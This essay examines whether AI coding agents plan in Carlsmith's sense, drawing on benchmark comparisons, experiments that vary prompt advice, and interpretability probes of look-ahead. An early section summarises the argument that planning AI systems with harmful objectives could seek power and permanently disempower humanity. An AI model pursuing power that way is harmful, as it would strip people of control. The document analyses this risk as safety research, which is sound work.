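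In a direct comparison on Verified, iCAT-Agent's extra structure cost only one or two cents more per task than the small agent. It helped more when the issue was missing information. On such issues, GPT-5-mini's resolve rate rose from 51.8% to 62.0%, and MiniMax M2.5's rose from 73.4% to 77.4%. On issues with all four kinds of information, MiniMax M2.5 gained less than three percentage points.

These gains are large enough to show that scaffolds matter for models of this strength. On Verified, though, newer models have brought larger gains. GPT-5.6 Luna, one of the cheaper models of 2026, scored 93.0% in mini-SWE-agent at four cents per task in Vals AI's test, compared with 64.6% for GPT-5-mini in iCAT-Agent. Chen and colleagues didn't test a model as strong as Luna, and a score of 93.0% leaves little room on Verified to measure whether their structure would still help one.

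## How much of the planning is done by the model?

In today's coding agents, the model makes most of the decisions during a repair. But people often suggest an order of work in the prompt, and many models follow a similar order without the suggestion, apparently because they learned it in training. There is less evidence that models predict what an action will do before they take it.

These differences matter for one of the main arguments about the dangers of advanced AI. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith (2022), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, examines the worry that people could lose control of AI systems that seek power. He limits the argument to systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring real power, such as science or hacking, that engage in "agentic planning", and that understand what gaining power over people would let them do. Planning matters because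 power helps with almost any objective, so a system that works out how to reach its objective may find that gaining power is a useful step. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) sets out the rest of the argument, in which some of these systems have harmful objectives, seek power and together permanently disempower humanity.

Descriptions of coding agents often resemble Carlsmith's description of planners. *Can Coding Agents Be General Agents?* (2026), for example, describes an agent as a system that pursues a goal autonomously, and says coding agents have a "self-governed feedback loop". If that is accurate, coding agents may already have one of Carlsmith's three properties.

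### What Carlsmith means by planning

A system engages in agentic planning if it makes and carries out "plans, in pursuit of objectives, on the basis of models of the world". Such a model represents how actions lead to outcomes, and the system uses it to pick actions whose outcomes suit its objectives. For the comma bug, a planner might represent the fact that the log messages also use `join_fields`, predict that changing it would break them, and therefore edit `export.py` instead.

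Carlsmith counts a system as planning if others can predict its behaviour by assuming that it plans, even if it contains no explicit planning procedure. He applies the same standard to machines as to people, who may not contain such a procedure either but do something "close enough" for these predictions to work. The system's objectives can be complicated and changeable, and it can plan in some situations and not in others. It may have no objective until someone gives it a task, and it may plan a single action instead of a series.

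Carlsmith counts AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, as a planner, but not a thermostat or a ball rolling down a hill. He also excludes systems that write plans without using them to choose their own actions, as a language model can when asked for a business plan. A model that lists five steps for fixing the comma bug has therefore planned the repair, in his sense, only if the list guides what it does.

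### Who makes each decision

The table shows who makes each of seven decisions during a repair. "Advised" means people suggest a choice in the prompt but the program doesn't enforce it.

| Decision | Agentless | SWE-agent | mini-SWE-agent | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order of steps | Fixed by people | Advised by people | Advised by people | Made by the model, with advice to keep a task list on long jobs |
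| What to read | Made by the model, within limits fixed by people | Made by the model | Made by the model | Made by the model |
| When to run code | Fixed by people | Advised by people | Advised by people | Made by the model, sometimes with advice from the project's instruction file |
| When to revise a patch | Fixed by people (never) | Made by the model | Made by the model | Made by the model |
| Number of attempts | Fixed by people (40 patches) | Made by the model, within a budget | Made by the model, within a budget | Made by the model, within any limit the user sets |
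| Which patch to submit | Fixed by people (tests and a vote) | Made by the model | Made by the model | Made by the model |
| When to stop | Fixed by people | Made by the model, within a budget | Made by the model, within a budget | Made by the model, within any limit the user sets |

In Agentless, people set six of the seven decisions in advance and share the seventh with the model. In SWE-agent and mini-SWE-agent, people advise the model on two of the decisions and leave the other five to it.

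Some systems fall between fixed pipelines and autonomous agents. RepairAgent, an earlier program-repair agent, lets the model choose its actions but moves it through a fixed set of stages, each with its own tools. Roychoudhury, Păsăreanu and colleagues (2025) describe this design in *Agentic AI Software Engineer* and treat the degree of autonomy as a decision every designer has to make.

The table only covers decisions made during a run. It leaves out earlier decisions by the people who wrote the tools and trained the model. It also doesn't show how the model reached its choices, so a model that chose every step could still have been repeating a learned pattern.

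### If a fixed sequence does as well, is success evidence of planning?

One view is that an agent's success on these tasks is no evidence that its model planned, because a fixed pipeline can solve about as many of them. Roychoudhury and colleagues come close to this view when they write that Agentless has no autonomy but is still an "AI software engineer". In *From Plan to Action*, Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026) make the related point that unless researchers check how an agent worked, they can't tell whether it solved a task through sound strategy or because it had seen the answer in training.

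A rough calculation shows how little one success would prove. It treats an agent's resolve rate as the success rate of a model that plans, and the pipeline's rate as that of a model that doesn't:

```
odds that the model planned, given that it succeeded
    = odds beforehand × (success rate with planning
                         / success rate without planning)

GPT-5:          49.0 / 45.2 ≈ 1.08   (SWE-agent / Agentless)
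Claude Opus 4:  72.5 / 53.0 ≈ 1.37   (agent / Agentless with one patch)
```

With GPT-5, a resolved task would raise the odds by only 8%. The increase is larger for Claude Opus 4, so the argument is weaker for models that do much better as agents.

The best objection is that Agentless doesn't show what happens without planning, because its designers planned the repair in advance. An agent doesn't have their fixed sequence of steps. If its model did no planning and had no routine to follow, it would search and edit more or less at random and rarely fix anything. So a successful agent must get its order of work from the prompt, from training or from the model's reasoning during the run.

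This objection seems right, but if the order of work came from the prompt or from training, it wouldn't show that the model planned. Researchers have to look at what the agent did during the run to find out where the order came from.

### Equal scores, different processes

Shu, Chong and colleagues (*What Resolve Rate Hides*, 2026) argue that systems with equal scores can work in very different ways. They compared 2,500 runs, covering all 500 Verified tasks with five combinations of model and coding tool. In one example, Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6 fixed a bug in pytest, a testing tool, in 10 steps without a failed action, while OpenCode with GLM-5 took 49 steps and failed repeatedly before fixing the same bug.

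The table shows two pairs of systems with nearly equal resolve rates. The other figures are medians per task.

| | Claude Code, Opus 4.6 | Codex, GPT-5.4 | OpenCode, Opus 4.6 | OpenCode, GLM-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resolved | 77.4% | 78.4% | 71.4% | 71.6% |
| Steps | 27 | 24 | 17 | 33 |
| Tool calls | 25 | 41 | 16.5 | 33 |
| Actions that failed | 3.3% | 8.0% | 4.4% | 8.3% |
| Actions spent reading or searching files that the developer's fix didn't change | 17.6% | 14.3% | 10.2% | 18.1% |

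In OpenCode, GLM-5 took almost twice as many steps as Opus 4.6 and resolved the same share of tasks. Since two agents can work this differently and score the same, the similar scores of Agentless and an agent don't show that the agent was just following a hidden pipeline. The agents' models also chose their steps during the run, whereas Agentless follows the same sequence for every bug.

But an agent can take a different route each time without planning. The path of a ball rolling down a hill also depends on the ground, and Carlsmith doesn't count the ball as a planner. An agent could react to each error message without predicting what would come next. Some of the variation is also random. When Liu and colleagues ran the same agents three times with the same instructions, the sets of solved tasks differed significantly.

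The work by Shu and colleagues therefore shows that the agents worked differently, but not how much they planned.

### Can the whole system plan, whoever wrote its parts?

A third view is that the model and its scaffold can plan together, even if neither does so alone. Carlsmith allows for this, since he doesn't assume that a planner's parts must themselves be planners. In AlphaGo, for example, people wrote the procedure that searches through possible moves, and trained networks judge which moves look promising.

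Agentless has a similar division of labour. The model proposes patches, and the program tests them on a copy of the project before submitting one. The copy is a simple model of the world, because it shows how a patch would affect the tests. Carlsmith allows for planning a single action, so this arguably counts as a very limited kind of planning. It's much more limited than AlphaGo's, which considers sequences of moves. Agentless only compares finished patches, and it can't change its approach to suit a bug.

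Researchers have a practical reason to evaluate these systems as a whole. *Large Language Models at the Intersection of Software Engineering and Software Security* (Lin, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a result as the joint product of seven things, including the model, its tools, its budget and any human help.

In the runs collected by Shu and colleagues, GPT-5.4 resolved 78.4% of tasks in Codex but 64.2% in OpenCode. It took a median of 24 steps per task in Codex and 14 in OpenCode, and the share of its actions that failed was more than twice as high in OpenCode. Some of what looks like the model's persistence or care may therefore come from the tool around it.

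The main objection is that this view counts too many things as planning. If a fixed program that tests 40 patches can count as part of a planner, so can many ordinary programs, and we learn little about a system's danger by calling it a planner. Agentless can't apply its procedure to a new goal because the program only accepts patches, whereas a model that can organize its own work could do so in other tools and on other tasks.

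Carlsmith partly answers this by treating similarity to human planning as a matter of degree that depends on how sophisticated and flexible the plans are. Agentless ranks very low by that measure. It's therefore reasonable to say that a whole system plans, but anyone assessing a model's risks still needs to know how much of the planning would remain if someone removed or replaced the scaffold.

### What happens when the advice changes

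Liu and colleagues tested how much of an agent's order of work depends on its instructions. They ran SWE-agent with four models on 497 SWE-bench Verified tasks and changed the advice in the prompt. The standard advice has four phases: read the relevant code, write a test that reproduces the bug, patch the code, and check the patch with tests. Other versions removed a phase, added one, reordered the phases, repeated the advice every five steps, or left it out. Including runs on SWE-bench Pro, they analysed 21,120 trajectories.

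They scored how closely each run followed the advice. Suppose an agent working on the comma bug writes a test first, then reads the code, patches it, checks the patch and runs the project's existing tests:

```
coverage    = advised phases that appear / advised phases        = 4/4 = 1
order       = most phases that first appear in the advised order
              / advised phases                                   = 3/4 = 0.75
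fidelity    = advised phases / all phases, advised or not        = 4/5 = 0.8

compliance  = cube root of (1 × 0.75 × 0.8)                      ≈ 0.84
```

Running the existing tests lowers the score because the standard advice doesn't mention it, so a low score can reflect good judgment.

The models differed in how they responded to the standard advice and in what they did without it. Devstral-small is a 24-billion-parameter coding model from the French company Mistral.

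| Model | With the standard advice | Without any advice | Effect of removing the advice on tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Devstral-small | Follows the order and adds other steps | Mostly keeps the same order | Small drop |
| GPT-5 mini | Often skips the reproduction test on easy bugs | Keeps most of the order, often without the reproduction test | Small drop |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Often skips phases or changes their order | Mostly just reads and patches | Larger drop |
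| DeepSeek-R1 | Follows the advice least | Mostly just reads and patches | Largest drop |

Devstral-small and GPT-5 mini had apparently learned a suitable order of steps and could follow it without a reminder. The DeepSeek models depended more on advice from people, even though they often ignored parts of it. Liu and colleagues suggest that advice can help keep a model's reasoning on track even when the model doesn't follow it exactly.

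Advice sometimes did harm. Without it, GPT-5 mini solved 34 tasks that it had failed with the standard version, although only four remained when the researchers excluded tasks whose results varied between identical runs. For Devstral-small, 16 of 28 remained. In the cases they examined, the model had followed the advice to reproduce the bug, written a faulty test and then kept trying to pass it. Without the advice, it skipped the test and wrote a correct patch. The designers of Agentless had worried about this kind of failure. However, Liu and colleagues warn that the model may have remembered some of these fixes from training.

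### A plan or a learned routine?

When the researchers told the models to patch the code first and write the reproduction test afterwards, Devstral-small often wrote the test first anyway. This was the strongest sign of a routine. Liu and colleagues offer two kinds of explanation for such behaviour, either of which would produce the same choice of steps. The model may override a poor order because another works better, or it may have learned one workflow so thoroughly that it has trouble following any other.

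GPT-5 mini's behavior is better evidence of judgment. It often went straight from reading to patching on easy bugs and followed the full order more closely on hard ones. The issues for easy bugs tended to contain enough information to find the fault. Even this could be a learned rule, such as "write a test if the bug looks hard", but that would be more flexible than always writing a test.

A model can learn a routine from sources such as human examples, rewards and a pipeline written by people. Kimi-Dev, for example, used skills from separate pipeline steps when working as an agent. Learning a routine from others doesn't rule out planning, though, since human programmers also learn from teachers and colleagues to reproduce a bug before fixing it.

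Carlsmith similarly argues that finding simple rules inside a system doesn't settle whether the system plans, because all complex thinking consists of many small steps that could look like reflexes on their own. He contrasts pulling a hand away from a hot stove, which is a reflex, with organizing a trip across a country, which is a plan. His standard is whether the system's behaviour as a whole is flexible enough to resemble organizing the trip.

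One way to distinguish planning from habit is to test agents on tasks where the usual routine is a bad idea. If reproducing a bug would delete the user's data, an agent that plans should notice this beforehand and find another way to check its fix, while an agent with only a fixed habit would reproduce the bug anyway. The experiments by Liu and colleagues changed the instructions but kept ordinary bug-fixing tasks, so the usual routine nearly always remained sensible.

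Their results on SWE-bench Pro suggest that agents follow the routine less closely on harder tasks. On 31 Python tasks that at least one of the models could solve, compliance with the instructed plans was 13% lower on average. The agents gave up on writing reproduction tests early and more often checked patches with the project's existing tests. That may have been a sensible adjustment, but many of the DeepSeek runs kept reading and patching without reaching the checking phase.

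### Keeping to a plan and recovering from failure

Repeating the standard advice every five steps raised the number of tasks solved for all four models, probably because the original instructions lose influence as the history fills with code and error messages. The reminders stopped some runs from drifting into irrelevant folders. This shows that the scaffold can take over part of the work of keeping to a plan. It doesn't show that the models couldn't plan, since people use checklists for the same reason.

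The survey by Jiang and colleagues finds that agents don't always carry out their own plans faithfully. In METR's test, by contrast, Claude Code kept to its four-step plan and submitted a solution that it had just found to be poor. A planner in Carlsmith's sense would have to change its plan when its understanding of the situation changed.

Shu and colleagues looked for runs in which an agent had a planning tool but made at least five edits without first using it. This happened in 13.3% of failed runs and 9.1% of successful ones. But hard tasks need more edits and fail more often, so difficulty could explain the gap. A model can also plan in its ordinary reasoning, without the tool.

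Their data on stuck agents has the same problem. They define a search loop as ten or more searches or file reads without an edit or test in between. These loops appeared in 56.1% of failed runs and 41.1% of successful ones, and were about twice as common on hard tasks as on easy ones. They were also more common in failed runs on SWE-bench Pro, which makes them a fairly reliable warning sign. But many successful runs contained them too, so a loop doesn't prove that an agent is stuck.

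Comparing failed and successful runs on the same task partly controls for difficulty. Shu and colleagues found that failed runs typically began working on different functions from successful runs about 20 steps before the end, so the agents had time to correct their course but didn't. This doesn't show that the divergence caused the failures, because working on different functions can sometimes lead to equally good fixes.

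Agents recover from failures in many cases, as OpenCode did in its 49-step repair of pytest. GPT-5 mini solved far fewer tasks when Liu and colleagues removed the checking phase from the advice it was given, which suggests that it relied on finding and correcting its own bad patches. To recover this way, a model has to choose a new step after seeing a failure, but it doesn't have to foresee the failure.

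### Choosing a step and predicting its result

An agent can choose good steps without predicting much. In the comma-bug example, the agent broke the log test and then moved its fix to `export.py`. An agent that expected the log test to fail would have edited `export.py` from the start. Both agents would choose their own steps and submit the same patch, but only the second would be doing what Carlsmith describes, because it foresaw the failure.

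Researchers have begun to train agents specifically to predict the results of their actions. *ANTE* (2026) trains a coding agent to state what it expects from a command, such as whether a test will pass, before running it. The actual result serves as a training signal. When the trained agent predicts failure or isn't sure, the system can sample other actions, rank them by the agent's predictions and carry out the highest-ranked one.

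This comes close to Carlsmith's definition, since the system uses predicted outcomes to choose an action. But people designed the procedure, so the model and scaffold share the planning. The researchers present anticipation as an improvement on reacting to failures, which suggests they think ordinary agents anticipate too little.

*Software World Models* (2026) takes a similar approach. Its system tries out many changes to software, learns their effects and uses what it learned to improve the agent's decisions before the agent acts. The same agent did better on software it hadn't seen in training. If better prediction improves an agent's choices, the agent probably hadn't been predicting as well as it could.

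No agent can predict everything a program will do from reading its code. *Software World Models* points out that knowing part of a system's structure isn't enough to determine how the rest will behave, and that some faults only appear when the program runs. Running a test is therefore often sensible even for a good planner, and an agent that experiments a lot may just lack information.

### Do models look ahead internally?

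A model might plan without writing its plan down, so some researchers look for signs of look-ahead in its internal activity. *Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents* (2026) studied two open models running in mini-SWE-agent. The researchers trained probes, simple programs that predict a particular fact from a model's internal activity. The probes could predict the outcome of a future edit up to about 25 steps before the agent made it.

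This is the most direct internal evidence about repair agents, but it has an alternative explanation. The model may represent only how hard the bug is, and edits to easy bugs are more likely to succeed. A probe could then predict the outcome even if the model had not planned a particular edit.

*Goal Encoding in LLMs* (2026) found look-ahead over a much shorter distance. When a model wrote a sorting program in several stages, the researchers could read its next sub-goal, such as dividing a list into halves, from its internal activity several tokens before it wrote the code. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) measured how quickly such information fades in GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model from OpenAI. In a navigation task with four possible moves, the best probe predicted the next move 66.49% of the time, but all of the next seven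 moves only 3.8% of the time. Random guessing would get all seven right about 0.006% of the time, so the model held some information about its later path. The researchers conclude that it had a coarse plan.

Reading information from a model doesn't show that the model uses it. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) gives the example of a model that always writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could predict its later numbers, but the model wouldn't need to plan them. Similarly, if a coding agent runs the tests after every edit, a probe could predict the next test run even if the agent hadn't planned it.

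Hanna and Ameisen therefore require evidence that an internal representation of a later word both causes the model to write that word and shapes the words that lead up to it. They tested this with sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where the model must write "an" before "accountant". The largest model they examined internally, Qwen-3 14B, had active features for "accountant" before it wrote the article. Switching such features off made the correct "an" less likely, and strengthening them where the model had failed made it more likely.

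That is planning one word ahead, and the same family of models planned much less over longer distances. When completing rhyming couplets, they often identified a rhyme in advance but seldom shaped the rest of the line to lead up to it. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) found a similar gap between having information and using it. In most of the models it tested, including Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters and Llama-3 models with up to 70 billion, probes found signs of a plan at a line break, but the models' later output depended on the last word instead.

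These experiments used smaller models than the best coding agents do, and mostly short texts. How far ahead a model looks may also depend on the task, as *Internal Planning in Language Models* (Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues, 2025) found by comparing artificial grammars, path-finding and ordinary language. A causal test on a repair agent would change the internal activity that seems to represent a future edit, then check whether the agent searches different files and writes a different patch.
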